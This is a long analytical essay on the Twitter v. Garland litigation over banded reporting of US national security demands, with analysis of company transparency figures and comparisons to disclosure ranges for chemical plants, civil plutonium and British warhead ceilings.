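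She wrote that Steinbach had not explained what an adversary could infer from Twitter's own figures, and she called his account of the mosaic theory "generic, and seemingly boilerplate". Nothing showed that the FBI had considered the number of demands Twitter received or its hundreds of millions of users. The government had also offered no evidence that Congress chose its bands because more precise figures would be dangerous.

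Gonzalez Rogers also pointed out that the government had first classified its own national totals for 2013 as Top Secret, the label for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". It declassified them in June 2014 and did not claim that any such damage had followed. This suggests that a classification label is a poor measure of how much harm releasing a number would do. It is weaker evidence that Twitter could safely publish its own figures, because McCabe had already argued that national totals are safer to release than company totals.

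The judge told the government it could try again with better evidence, and ordered it to process security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check in September 2018. The government still refused to show him Steinbach's classified declaration because it said he had no "need to know" what was in it.

When Twitter asked the court to give Rubin access, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence from a lawsuit. It supported the claim with a new classified declaration by Michael McGarrity, the acting head of the National Security Branch. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of Classified Declaration of Michael C. McGarrity* (2019) records that its lawyers placed the declaration in secure storage on March 15, 2019, for the judge to read in private.

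McGarrity wrote his declaration to keep secrets from Twitter's lawyer, but it also persuaded the judge that the limits on the report were lawful. In June 2019 she announced that she was inclined to reverse her decision. Both sides asked her not to use the declaration for that purpose, and the government filed new public and classified declarations by Jay Tabb, McGarrity's successor as head of the branch.

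The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the government on April 17, 2020. Its *Order Granting Government's Motion for Summary Judgment* relies on all three classified declarations, including McGarrity's. The court found that disclosing the figures could be expected to cause "grave or imminent harm" even years later, and that the government could not have tailored its restrictions any more narrowly. The order discusses the declarations in one paragraph and does not compare the government's bands with any alternative.

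### What the FBI feared from finer figures

Tabb's public declaration, which Bress and VanDyke quote at length, lists three things that detailed figures would reveal: small rises and falls over time, whether the government was collecting the content of messages or only data about them, and whether and when a company had received a particular type of demand. The last could expose what the government was able to collect.

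To see how the formats differ, suppose a company receives no NSLs in a year, but its FISA orders rise from 12 in the first half to 30 in the second.

| Format | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cole letter, separate | 0–999 for each type | 0–999 for each type |
| Cole letter, combined | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| Twitter, bands of 100 | no NSLs, 1–99 FISA orders | no NSLs, 1–99 FISA orders |
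| Twitter, bands of 25 | 1–24 | 25–49 |
| Twitter, exact | no NSLs, 12 FISA orders | no NSLs, 30 FISA orders |

Cole's formats hide both the increase and the absence of NSLs. Twitter's bands of 100 show that the company received only FISA orders but hide the increase. The combined bands of 25 show the increase but not which kind of demand caused it. Only the exact counts show both. The FBI could therefore have had good reasons to block the exact counts and weaker ones to block either set of bands, but neither court publicly discussed the exact counts separately from the bands.

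Tabb's concern about trends also applies mainly to small counts. Readers can already see trends in large counts under the official bands, as they can with Google's account totals. Twitter's proposal to use bands of 25 suggests that it expected its own counts to be small.

### Harmless figures in combination

Tabb also repeated the government's 2013 argument that if one company won, others would follow. He told the court that if Twitter won, other providers "would almost certainly seek" to publish the same details, and adversaries could combine them.

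A reader who learns that a messaging service received 30 FISA orders can't tell whether that is many or few. With exact figures from ten similar services, the reader could rank the services, and after several years of reports might see the FBI shift its attention from one to another.

Twitter objected that the FBI had to judge the company's own report, not what others might publish later. Bress and VanDyke disagreed, reasoning that the FBI could study the harm from one report and still count the harm from reading it beside similar ones. They were right about the inference, since what a reader can learn from a number always depends on what else the reader knows. But a win for Twitter would not automatically have given other companies the same right. A court could have allowed bands of 100 for a service with hundreds of millions of users and refused them for one with a few thousand.

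The larger problem is that the argument has no obvious limit. Any figure reveals more when readers can compare it with others, including the bands the government permits. Gonzalez Rogers raised this in 2017, citing an appeals court's warning that the "seemingly unlimited logic" of the mosaic theory could be used to keep almost anything related to national security secret. Using the theory to choose a band width would require an estimate of how much more an adversary could learn from bands of 100 than from bands of 250, and the public record of the case doesn't contain one.

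### The dispute over zero

Twitter also wanted to be free to say so if it had received no FISA orders, or none of a particular kind. Tabb replied that the official bands include zero so that adversaries cannot tell which services the government is not watching, or notice when it starts watching one.

Twitter responded with transparency reports from five companies, Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest, that had each reported zero national security demands for at least one period. The judge accepted that the reports existed, though not that they were true, and she did not discuss their implications in her ruling. The reports were still relevant evidence. Wickr, for example, was an encrypted messaging service of the kind a cautious spy might choose, and anyone could already read that it had reported no demands.

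The government could still argue that it has no power to silence a company under no gag order, and that more reported zeros would make the problem worse. But the rule then conceals zeros only at companies that have received some other demand. A company with one NSL and no FISA orders can't report that it has no FISA orders, while a company with neither can report both zeros.

The gag laws also do not clearly cover a report of zero orders. They forbid a company to reveal that the government has sought information, and a company that says "no FISA orders" reveals no order. VanDyke answered that the gag laws, read together with § 1874, forbid all totals outside the permitted formats. In a footnote to the 2020 order, Gonzalez Rogers had called the government's similar argument unpersuasive, because disclosing a particular order is "completely distinct" from disclosing how many there were. She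 also ruled against Twitter, but because she accepted that the government had properly classified the figures.

### How the limits survived strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny, the First Amendment test that the five companies invoked in 2013, requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A restriction fails if a milder one would work at least as well.

The appeals court held that its earlier decision on gags for individual national security letters required ordinary strict scrutiny, a test neither side wanted. The government asked for a weaker test because Twitter knew the figures only through its part in secret investigations. Twitter asked for a stronger one, based on the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. In its earlier decision, the appeals court had also said that a restriction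 need not be perfectly tailored, which made the test easier for the government to pass.

Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the appeal depended on whether the restrictions on Twitter's report were narrowly tailored to that interest. On March 6, 2023, the three judges unanimously upheld the judgment for the government. Bress, writing for himself and Judge Carlos Bea, found that the FBI had studied the particular harm that Twitter's report would cause. He wrote that courts should defer to the government's factual judgments about national security but not to its reading of the First Amendment. He was convinced mainly by the classified evidence, which gave "granular details" of the threats that Tabb had described publicly only in general terms.

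VanDyke agreed with the result but thought Tabb's public declaration was enough. He argued that the limits were neither too broad nor too narrow, because they covered all the information that Congress and the executive branch had judged harmful and nothing else. This is close to circular, since bands of 10,000 would have passed the same test if Congress had chosen them. The argument also assumes that Congress made a judgment about risk, but the House committee gave no reason for any of the widths.

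Bress's reasoning avoids that problem, but outsiders can't check it, and the public record gives some reason to doubt it. In September 2014 the FBI treated anything more detailed than Cole's bands as classified. Nine months later, Congress allowed bands of 500 for separate categories and 100 for yearly totals. That makes it hard to maintain that the 2014 limits were the narrowest that could protect national security, though Congress may have accepted more risk than the FBI had wanted to take.

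By the time of the appeals court's decision in 2023, Twitter's figures were more than nine years old. They would have been of little use to someone choosing a messaging service then, but they might still have helped a foreign intelligence agency work out when the government gained access to a platform, and so which of its agents' old messages the FBI could have read. The classified declarations may explain why the danger lasts so long, but the public ones, as the judges quote them, do not.

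The judges decided only whether the government could block one company's report, which included exact counts for each type of demand. They did not find that 100 is the narrowest safe width for a band or that every band must start at zero. Nobody asked them to consider a more modest proposal, such as half-yearly totals in bands of 50 that include zero.

### Evidence that Twitter could not answer

Twitter argued that deciding the case on documents its lawyer, Rubin, could not see was unfair, especially after the FBI had cleared him. Carl Ghattas, another head of the National Security Branch, had told the court that showing Rubin the material would serve no government function, because he represented a private company suing the government. Judges, by contrast, needed the information to do their jobs, Ghattas said.

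The appeals court accepted this. It held that a party has no general right to see classified evidence just because it has sued, even if its lawyer has a security clearance. It said that Twitter had been able to argue its case from the public versions of the declarations, and that repeated review by judges at two levels reduced the risk of a mistake.

However, Bress also wrote that his analysis depended "principally" on the classified material. Twitter could answer the public declarations, but those didn't decide the case. Judges reading a declaration alone can notice gaps in it, as Gonzalez Rogers did with Steinbach's. They are less likely to know, for example, whether an adversary could already get the same information from other companies' reports. VanDyke's approach would have been fairer to Twitter, which had seen everything he relied on, but it would have based the ban on general statements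 of the kind the trial judge had found inadequate in 2017.

### Who must go to court, and how quickly

Twitter also challenged the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court set three conditions for such censorship. The censor may block speech only briefly before a court reviews the decision, the review must be quick, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. In Twitter's case, the FBI took five months to reply, and Twitter had to file the lawsuit.

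In 2020 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the review of Twitter's draft "closely resembles" the censorship in *Freedman*, but she did not rule on the point because she thought Twitter had not properly raised it. The appeals court ruled that the *Freedman* conditions do not apply to information a company receives in confidence from the government. It added that Twitter had received much of the same protection, since the government bore the burden of proof and the company had sued within a month of the FBI's refusal without apparent difficulty.

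That description fits Twitter, which could afford years of litigation. A small email provider might not sue, and the FBI's answer would then be final. The time limits also did little to help Twitter, whose case over six months of data lasted more than nine years.

Twitter also complained that the ban had no end date. VanDyke replied that companies can ask a court to review a gag, and that classification normally expires after ten years, although officials can extend it to 25. The point about classification does not fit well with his view that the gag laws, not classification, stopped Twitter from publishing. If he was right, Twitter could not release the figures even after they were declassified.

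### The Supreme Court's refusal

The EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security. It argued that a ban on speech before publication must pass an "extraordinarily exacting" test and that the appeals court had applied a much more deferential one. It also worried that the government would use the decision to silence people involved in investigations unrelated to national security. The court reasoned that information about government demands differs from a film or a news article because the government supplied it in confidence. But unlike a former intelligence officer who signed a secrecy agreement, Twitter had not sought a confidential relationship with the FBI. The government imposed one by sending it demands.

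The American Civil Liberties Union joined the EFF in asking the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling's reasoning could permit broad limits on what people say about their dealings with the government (ACLU, 2023). The court denied the request.

Twitter, by then renamed X Corp., asked the Supreme Court to take the case on September 28, 2023. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland* lists two questions: whether the *Freedman* conditions apply, and whether courts should use the stricter test Twitter had wanted from the start. X Corp. did not ask the justices to choose a band width in either question. Raymond (2024) reported in *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge* that X Corp. called it "critical" for the justices to set clear standards.

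The Supreme Court declined to hear Twitter's appeal on January 8, 2024. That does not mean the Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit's decision, which binds federal courts only in the western states the circuit covers, including California. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that the *Freedman* conditions apply to gags on individual NSLs, so a company there could still bring the procedural challenge that Twitter lost.

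## What companies' banded reports have told the public, 2014 to 2026

While Twitter fought the limits in court, other companies published figures that followed them. On February 3, 2014, a week after the settlement, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, LinkedIn and Tumblr released new figures, most of them in bands of 1,000. The table shows what four of these companies reported about FISA orders for content in the first half of 2013.

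| Company | Orders | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0–999 | 5,000–5,999 |
| Google | 0–999 | 9,000–9,999 |
| Microsoft | 0–999 | 15,000–15,999 |
| Yahoo | 0–999 | 30,000–30,999 |

Anderson (2014) noted in *More companies report under loosened rules on national security orders* that the companies reported the same number of demands but very different numbers of accounts. Yahoo's orders covered at least five times as many accounts as Facebook's.

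Reporters soon added the bands together. Scurria (2014), in *Tech Giants Offer New Data On Gov't Spy Requests*, put the total at at least 59,000 accounts, the sum of the four bands' lower edges. The upper edges add up to 62,996, so the total seemed known to within about 4,000. But Google's figure was wrong. With its 2017 correction to 14,000–14,499, the lower edges add up to 64,000, more than the original maximum.

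The same error created a false trend. *Internet firms release data on NSA requests* (Liedtke, 2014) described an "unusual spike" at Google in the second half of 2012, when the figure reached 12,000–12,999 before apparently falling to 9,000–9,999. It added that the government's restrictions had prevented any explanation. Google's corrected table shows no spike, and the number rises steadily from 10,500–10,999 in early 2012 to 15,500–15,999 in late 2013.

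The figures could not support Liedtke's further claim that the government was collecting data on thousands of Americans, because the bands do not separate Americans from foreigners and Section 702 covers only foreigners abroad. The number of accounts can also exceed the number of people. Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, pointed out in SecurityWeek that one person may have several accounts, each of which the company counts separately.

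The figures also left out any data the NSA took by tapping the links between companies' data centers, as Snowden's documents indicated it was doing.

### Hundreds of orders, tens of thousands of accounts

The next table gives more recent figures, in bands of 500, from Apple, Google and Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report*.

| Figure | Apple, July–Dec. 2025 | Google, July–Dec. 2023 | Microsoft, Jan.–June 2023 |
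|---|---|---|---|
| FISA content orders | 500–999 | 0–499 | 0–499 |
| Accounts | 77,500–77,999 | 118,000–118,499 | 24,000–24,999 |
| FISA non-content orders | 500–999 | 0–499 | 0–499 |
| Accounts | 61,500–61,999 | 31,500–31,999 | 0–499 |
| NSLs | 0–499 | 500–999 | 0–499 |
| Accounts | 1,500–1,999 | 2,000–2,499 | 0–499 |

Microsoft's band of 24,000–24,999 is twice as wide as the others in its recent reports, possibly because of a typing error.

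Order bands that start at zero are meant to hide whether a company received any orders, but the account figures often reveal that it did. Google reported 0–499 content orders, but they covered at least 118,000 accounts, so there must have been at least one order. The same is true of Apple's NSLs. Including zero in the lowest band therefore protects a company only when its account figure is also in the lowest band, as with Microsoft's NSLs.

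Apple's report also shows that the number of orders is a poor guide to the number of accounts they cover. Its US content orders covered between 78 and 156 accounts each, on average. In the same six months Apple received 2,000–2,499 British warrants covering 2,000–2,499 accounts, or about one account per warrant. The United States sought the content of at least 31 times as many accounts as Britain did, even though Britain made more demands.

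Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes the same format. It covers Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other services together unless it notes otherwise, so someone choosing between WhatsApp and Instagram would learn little from it, however narrow the bands were.

### Ten years of account figures

Google's count of accounts affected by content orders is one of the longest series. The table also shows counts from Microsoft and Apple, which until 2018 published only a combined total for all national security demands.

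| First half of | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17,000–17,499 | 19,000–19,999 | 0–249 (all demands) |
| 2017 | 35,000–35,499 | 12,500–12,999 | 9,005–9,249 (all demands) |
| 2020 | 73,500–73,999 | 14,000–14,499 | 20,500–20,999 |
| 2023 | 115,000–115,499 | 24,000–24,999 | 50,500–50,999 |

By the second half of 2023, Google's figure was between 6.7 and 7.0 times its level in the first half of 2014, an average increase of 22% to 23% a year. The bands therefore leave hardly any doubt about the growth rate. Of the 19 changes from one half-year to the next, 17 were certainly increases and one, in early 2020, was certainly a decrease, of between 501 and 1,499 accounts. The direction of the remaining change, between late 2015 and early 2016, is unclear because both figures are in the same band.

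Readers can also compare companies. In early 2014 Microsoft had more affected accounts than Google, but by early 2023 Google had at least 4.6 times as many as Microsoft. Apple's figure rose by at least 44%, from 34,500–34,999 in late 2022 to 50,500–50,999 in early 2023.

The bands do not show why the counts changed. Google's count could have risen because the government was watching more people, because more of its targets used Gmail, or because each target had more accounts. A reader can conclude that orders affected about seven times as many Google accounts, but not that surveillance became seven times as intrusive or that the government favored Google over other services.

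### Corrections and changes in counting

Even the trends are reliable only if companies count correctly and consistently. In April 2017 Microsoft published a band of 1,000–1,499 content orders for the first half of 2016, up from 0–499. Fortune (2017) reported the rise, and BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter* described it as more than a doubling. Microsoft then corrected the band to 0–499. Its table now gives 1,000–1,499 as the number of accounts affected by non-content orders in the same half-year, so Microsoft may have put the figure in the wrong column.

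Facebook's *Revision of Foreign Surveillance Intelligence Act Content Requests Numbers* (2019) lowered the company's count of content orders for the first half of 2015 from 500–999 to 0–499, after an internal review found the error. In January 2021 Google corrected its FISA account figures for eight consecutive half-years, from late 2015 to early 2019. Anyone who studied the trend before then used wrong numbers for much of the period.

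A change in what a company counts can distort a series more than a mistake can. Apple's combined total of requests rose from 5,750–5,999 in late 2016 to 13,255–13,499 in early 2017, and Fortune (2017) reported that the cause was unclear. The total reached 16,005–16,249 in late 2017. In early 2018, Apple's three separate figures added up to at most 1,497. Apple had stopped counting individual requests and begun counting orders and letters, each of which can contain many requests, so the drop of more than 90% is not evidence that surveillance fell. The number of accounts rose by at least 5,251, even if every account in the two smaller categories was also in the largest one.

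Some bands in Apple's series also have odd lower edges, such as 503 or 1,508, probably because Apple adds letters whose gags the FBI has lifted. Three known letters would raise a minimum of 500 to 503 only if at least 500 other letters were still under a gag. Google and Facebook were right to replace 0–499 with 1–499, because one known letter rules out zero. Google leaves its 500–999 bands unchanged even for periods from which it has published letters.

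### The government's exact totals

ODNI's statistics for 2025, published in April 2026, give exact numbers where companies must use bands. The figures go down to a single order for two of the less common FISA powers, pen-register orders and business-records orders. A pen-register order lets the government record whom a person contacts and when, but not what they say. A business-records order requires a company to hand over existing records.

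| National figure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-register orders | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifiers collected | 0 | 30,301 | 19,484 |
| Business-records orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identifiers collected | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |

The identifier counts are estimates and include the phone numbers and email addresses of people who were in contact with a target. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of business-records orders fell by more than half, while the number of identifiers more than quadrupled. National order totals therefore measure the amount of data collected no better than company totals do.

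ODNI discloses that the only pen-register target in 2025 was not a "U.S. person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and some organizations. It could not have safely disclosed this for a single company. Readers can tell from a national total of one that the government used the power, but not which company was involved. A single business-records order can also apply to several providers. In ODNI's example, an order about one man with email accounts at three companies counts as one order and one target.

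This answers the government's argument that adversaries would use the figures to find unwatched services. It also answers the related fear, in Jay Tabb's declaration for the FBI, that adversaries would learn when a particular company first received a type of order. It does not answer Tabb's concern about trends, because the national figures show that pen-register orders went from zero in 2023 to one in 2024 and that the government now hardly uses the power. The government evidently accepts disclosing such trends when the figures cover the whole country.

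The case for hiding one company's zero is weaker when orders are this rare. If there was only one pen-register order in the country, readers already know that almost every company received none, so one email provider's report of zero would tell them next to nothing. But if every provider except one reported zero, readers would suspect the remaining one. The protection therefore depends on many companies staying silent, which supports the FBI's argument that harmless figures can be revealing when combined. For Section 702, with an estimated 349,823 targets, a zero from even one large email service would be informative.

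### Combining national totals with company bands

Readers can learn more from the exact totals by comparing them with a company's bands. Apple reported 500–999 non-content FISA orders in each half of 2025, or at least 1,000 for the year, but there were only three business-records orders and one pen-register order in the whole country. Unless Apple counts orders very differently from the government, nearly all of its non-content orders must have come under other parts of FISA, most likely Section 702, which can be used to demand non-content data as well as content, according to Microsoft's report. Congress allowed companies to publish a breakdown by legal authority only in bands of 1,000, but readers can work out much of Apple's breakdown by comparing its bands of 500 with the national totals.

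The estimated number of Section 702 targets rose by 20% in 2025, from 291,824. Between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, the number of Apple accounts subject to FISA content requests rose by between 1.3% and 2.6%, so most of the growth in targets was probably at other companies. This is uncertain because one target can have accounts at several companies, Apple's figure includes other FISA orders, and the 540-day delay for new services could hide an increase.

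The national chart gives annual totals of 8,865 to 11,158 NSLs for 2023 to 2025, containing 29,203 to 37,267 requests for information. Google received 500–999 letters in each half of 2023, or 1,000–1,998 in the year. Whichever total belongs to 2023, Google's share was between about 9% and 23%. Even this wide range shows that Google was a major recipient and that most letters went to others, which may include banks and credit agencies as well as internet companies.

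### OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies receive the same kinds of demands, because people's conversations with chatbots are stored like emails. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. These figures imply that the government did not use NSLs or FISA orders to collect data on thousands of ChatGPT accounts in those six months. OpenAI's format has no extra delay for new services, so the figures cover even products it had just launched.

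In the same half-year, OpenAI received 309 ordinary requests, including emergency requests, so national security demands could have made up between 0% and about 45% of its government requests.

The band is also too wide to show growth. OpenAI's ordinary requests for non-content data rose from 57 in the second half of 2024 to 224 a year later. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 for the first half of 2026, almost an elevenfold increase in 18 months. If national security demands had grown just as fast, from 20 to about 218, OpenAI would have reported 0–249 throughout.

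Anthropic chose the yearly format and reported 0–99 demands on 0–99 accounts for 2024, the same as for 2023. It therefore received at most 198 demands over the two years. Anthropic cannot legally publish its 2025 figure until the end of December 2026, and because its number of users is growing quickly, the 2024 limit may be a poor guide to how many demands it receives now.

The bands don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic received more national security demands. Anthropic could have received 90 in 2024 and OpenAI none in late 2025, or the other way around. The bands therefore keep a cautious user from choosing the less-watched service, as the FBI wants. The exact figures for ordinary requests are much easier to compare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 299 requests for content or other data, against Anthropic's 22. But these figures mostly reflect police work and the number of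 users, and may be a bad guide to the interests of intelligence agencies.

### Warrant canaries

A company that has received no demands can avoid the bands by publishing a warrant canary, a standing statement that no secret demand has arrived. The name refers to the birds that coal miners once took underground to detect poisonous gas. If the company later receives a demand with a gag, it can't announce it, but it can stop repeating a statement that is no longer true. Readers who notice the missing statement infer that a demand has arrived.

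Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists "None" in its table of national security requests for all 11 half-years from January 2020 to June 2025. If the next entry were a band, readers could date the suspected first demand to within six months.

A canary is less reliable than a number. A company might remove one because its lawyers became nervous, because it redesigned its website, or because it wanted to make future demands harder to detect. Once the canary is gone, its absence can't show whether the company has received one letter or 200. Removing it is also legally risky, because the gag forbids a company to reveal that a demand has arrived, and the government could argue that deliberately removing the canary reveals it. The company could reply that keeping the canary up would mean publishing a false statement.

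Canaries can also cover a single type of demand. Apple's report for late 2025 says, "To date, Apple has not received any orders for bulk data." This is important information that the bands omit, since they would count a bulk order as one order. But the statement has limited value as a warning because the law already prohibits the bulk collection of business records. It should remain true unless the law changes or the government violates the law.

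### Who has used the figures

Journalists have used the bands most, and privacy companies have supplied them with totals. Proton, which sells encrypted email, calculated that FISA content requests to Google had risen by 594% since 2014 and those to Apple by 274% between 2018 and 2023. Both percentages match the growth in the lower bounds of the companies' account bands. They are reasonable estimates of the growth in accounts (the true increase for Google is between 574% and 597%), but Proton was wrong to call them increases in requests. Google's count of content orders fell from the 500–999 band to the 0–499 band.

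Proton's figure for Meta was 2,171%. If Proton used the same method, the figure could reflect an increase from 7,000 to 159,000 accounts, among other possibilities. Such an increase would put Meta ahead of Google.

In April 2026 a Bloomberg article, published in The Star as *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026), brought Proton's totals to a wider audience. It reported that Apple, Google and Meta had shared information from more than 3.5 million accounts with the US government over a decade, or 6.7 million with FISA requests included. The number of different accounts is probably much lower, because the same account can be counted more than once. Microsoft's figures, for example, include every account under an order that was active during the period, so an account under surveillance for five years appears in ten reports. According to Google's *Requests for User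 Information FAQs*, an account named in two requests counts twice in the company's ordinary statistics.

Google's content figures for 2014 to 2023 add up to about 1.25 million accounts. That could be the number of different accounts if the government changed all its targets every six months. If it kept all its old targets and only added new ones, and Google counted them again each time, the number would be only about 118,000. The width of the bands changes the ten-year total by less than 1%, so a count of different accounts over several years would be more useful than narrower bands.

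Bloomberg's article also quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who wants to reform Section 702. He said the biggest technology companies were "a frequent and growing target for government surveillance" and called for stronger protections for Americans. His comment shows that totals based partly on bands had become part of the debate over renewing Section 702, though not that they changed anyone's vote. Wyden's claim depended only on the direction of the trend, which the bands show for companies with large counts, but they don't show how many of the accounts belonged to Americans. The clearest use of company reports in court was Twitter's, which relied on other companies' reports of zero instead of their bands.

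## Ranges and ceilings for chemicals, plutonium, warheads and air strikes, 1993 to 2026

The US bands cover government demands on companies. Governments also release coarse figures about their own weapons and military operations, and about industries that could supply weapons. The closest match to a banding rule is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993.

### Chemical plants

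The Convention bans chemical weapons, but many chemicals used as weapons or to make them also have ordinary uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants under the treaty, and its *Controlled Chemicals* gives examples from the list known as Schedule 3. Manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas, to make plastics, and triethanolamine, an ingredient for one type of mustard gas, is common in shampoo.

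The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a country to declare every site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year or is expected to make that much in the next. The declaration gives the site's owner, address and chemicals exactly, but the amount of each chemical only as one of five ranges.

| Declared range (tonnes a year) | Top divided by bottom |
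|---|---|
| 30 to 200 | 6.7 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10 |
| above 100,000 | no upper limit |

These bands widen roughly in proportion to a plant's output, which suits commercial secrecy because a competitor who saw one would learn the output only to within a factor of five to ten. Fixed-width bands would give the largest plants almost no protection.

The ranges also help the OPCW plan its inspections. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to routine inspection, so the boundary between the first two ranges shows which sites qualify. Above that boundary the exact tonnage matters less, and knowing that one site made 4,300 tonnes and another 6,100 would seldom change which sites are inspected. The OPCW picks sites at random, giving weight to geography and to what it knows about the chemical, the site and the work done there. The number of inspections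 is also limited. For Schedule 3 sites and other ordinary chemical sites together, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, and never more than 20. A country with 100 sites would get no more than eight.

The 200-tonne boundary is less clear for a site that makes several chemicals. The annex sets the inspection threshold at "200 tonnes aggregate". If this means adding the chemicals together, a site that makes 150 tonnes each of two chemicals is open to inspection, while a site that makes 50 tonnes of each is not. Both sites would declare the same range, 30 to 200 tonnes, for each chemical.

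Inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no longer than 24 hours. They can look at storage areas, feed pipes, control equipment and the outside of the reaction vessels, but they see production records only if the host country agrees. Their main task is to confirm that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes nerve agents, and they can take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. This access is probably enough to check a wide range. An engineer can judge from the size of the vessels and tanks whether a plant could make 5,000 tonnes a year, but would need the company's books to confirm a figure of 5,214.

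The lowest range is the hardest to check. A site that made 250 tonnes but declared 30 to 200 would avoid the routine inspection that might expose the false declaration. Companies have the most reason to cheat at this 200-tonne boundary, where routine inspections are least likely to catch them. Another country could still request a special inspection under a separate part of the treaty, but it would need some reason to suspect the site.

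Countries report the ranges to the OPCW, not to the public. Other member countries can ask for a list of declared sites with their addresses and chemicals, but the annex omits the production ranges from it. Each country must also declare its national production of each chemical, and the annex provides no ranges for those totals. If only one plant in a country makes phosgene, anyone who sees the national total knows that plant's output. If two companies each run one plant, either could subtract its own production from the total to find the other's. The ranges therefore conceal most where several plants make the same chemical.

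The guidance for British companies in UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) still uses the original annex's thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes. A government that stopped making these chemical declarations would break a treaty, but it could stop publishing figures for plutonium and warheads without breaking one.

### Civil plutonium

Plutonium from nuclear power programs can fuel reactors, but it can also go into bombs. In late 1997 nine countries (Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States) adopted common guidelines for managing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated them the next March as document INFCIRC/549, or IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). To increase "transparency and public understanding", the guidelines provide for yearly public figures on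 two kinds of material:

- separated plutonium that has not been in a reactor, rounded to 100 kg
- plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, rounded to 1,000 kg

Rounding produces a fixed-width band centered on the published number. A figure of 1,300 kg means the country holds between 1,250 and 1,350 kg.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make one bomb. The 100 kg rounding unit is therefore enough for about 12 bombs. A country reports its separated plutonium on four lines, for material in stores, in factories, in finished fuel and elsewhere. Rounding can put each line off by up to 50 kg, so the total can be off by up to 200 kg, enough for 25 bombs.

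A large theft could leave the public figures unchanged. If a store held 1,345 kg one year and 1,255 kg the next, the country would report 1,300 kg both times, even though enough plutonium for 11 bombs was missing. The guidelines rely on detailed accounting at each site to detect such losses. They also set controls on much smaller amounts, limiting where countries can store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium and requiring the strictest physical protection from 2 kg upward.

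The public figures are good enough for judging national policy. A later revision of the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004) added up the declarations for the end of 2008. Seven countries held 256 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, enough for some 32,000 bombs and about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Rounding to 100 kg does not hide an increase that large, so the public can see that countries were separating plutonium faster than they were using it.

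The coarser unit for spent fuel, 1,000 kg, has a different justification. The guidelines call these figures estimates, so the rounding may reflect a government's uncertainty as well as its secrecy. Spent fuel is also less useful to a bomb maker, who would first have to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste.

The guidelines have countries report holdings of less than 50 kg of separated plutonium "as such" instead of rounding them to zero, and China reported 40.9 kg for the end of 2016. A zero in these tables should therefore mean that a country has none, whereas the lowest US surveillance band is meant to hide whether the figure is zero. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether a country has any plutonium at all.

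The guidelines are voluntary, and countries have applied them differently. In its declaration for the end of 1997, which the IAEA circulated, the United States rounded its separated plutonium to 1,000 kg, ten times the agreed unit and enough for 125 bombs. Russia and China said they would count surplus military plutonium only after moving it to peaceful use. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that several countries with separated plutonium, including India, Italy and Spain, had not joined. China stopped filing declarations after the one for 2016. These gaps matter more than the rounding, because readers can allow for a rounding error of 50 kg but not for plutonium that countries do not declare.

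### Britain's warhead ceilings

Britain publishes the size of its nuclear arsenal as a ceiling, with no lower limit. For years it also published limits on the number of "operationally available" warheads, meaning those on its submarines or ready for quick loading, and on the number each submarine carried. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, traces these limits in *The UK Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* (King's College London, 2021).

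| Year of announcement | Whole stockpile | Operationally available | On each submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | not published | 200 | 48 |
| 2006 | not published | fewer than 160 | 48 |
| 2010 | no more than 225, falling to 180 by the mid-2020s | no more than 120 | 40 |
| 2021 | no more than 260 | not published | not published |

In March 2021, the UK Government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* abandoned the planned cut to 180 warheads and set a new ceiling of 260. It described the cut as "no longer possible" because of new threats, including changes in other countries' technology and nuclear doctrine.

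The new ceiling of 260 warheads was 44% above the target of 180 and about 15% above the previous ceiling of 225, which ministers used as their baseline. The UK Government's *Nuclear Myths BUSTING THE TOP 10 IR NUCLEAR MYTHS*, a list of answers to critics, said that 260 was neither a target nor the current stockpile. Britain's foreign ministry made the same point in a blog post (FCDO, 2021). Neither document gave the actual number of warheads.

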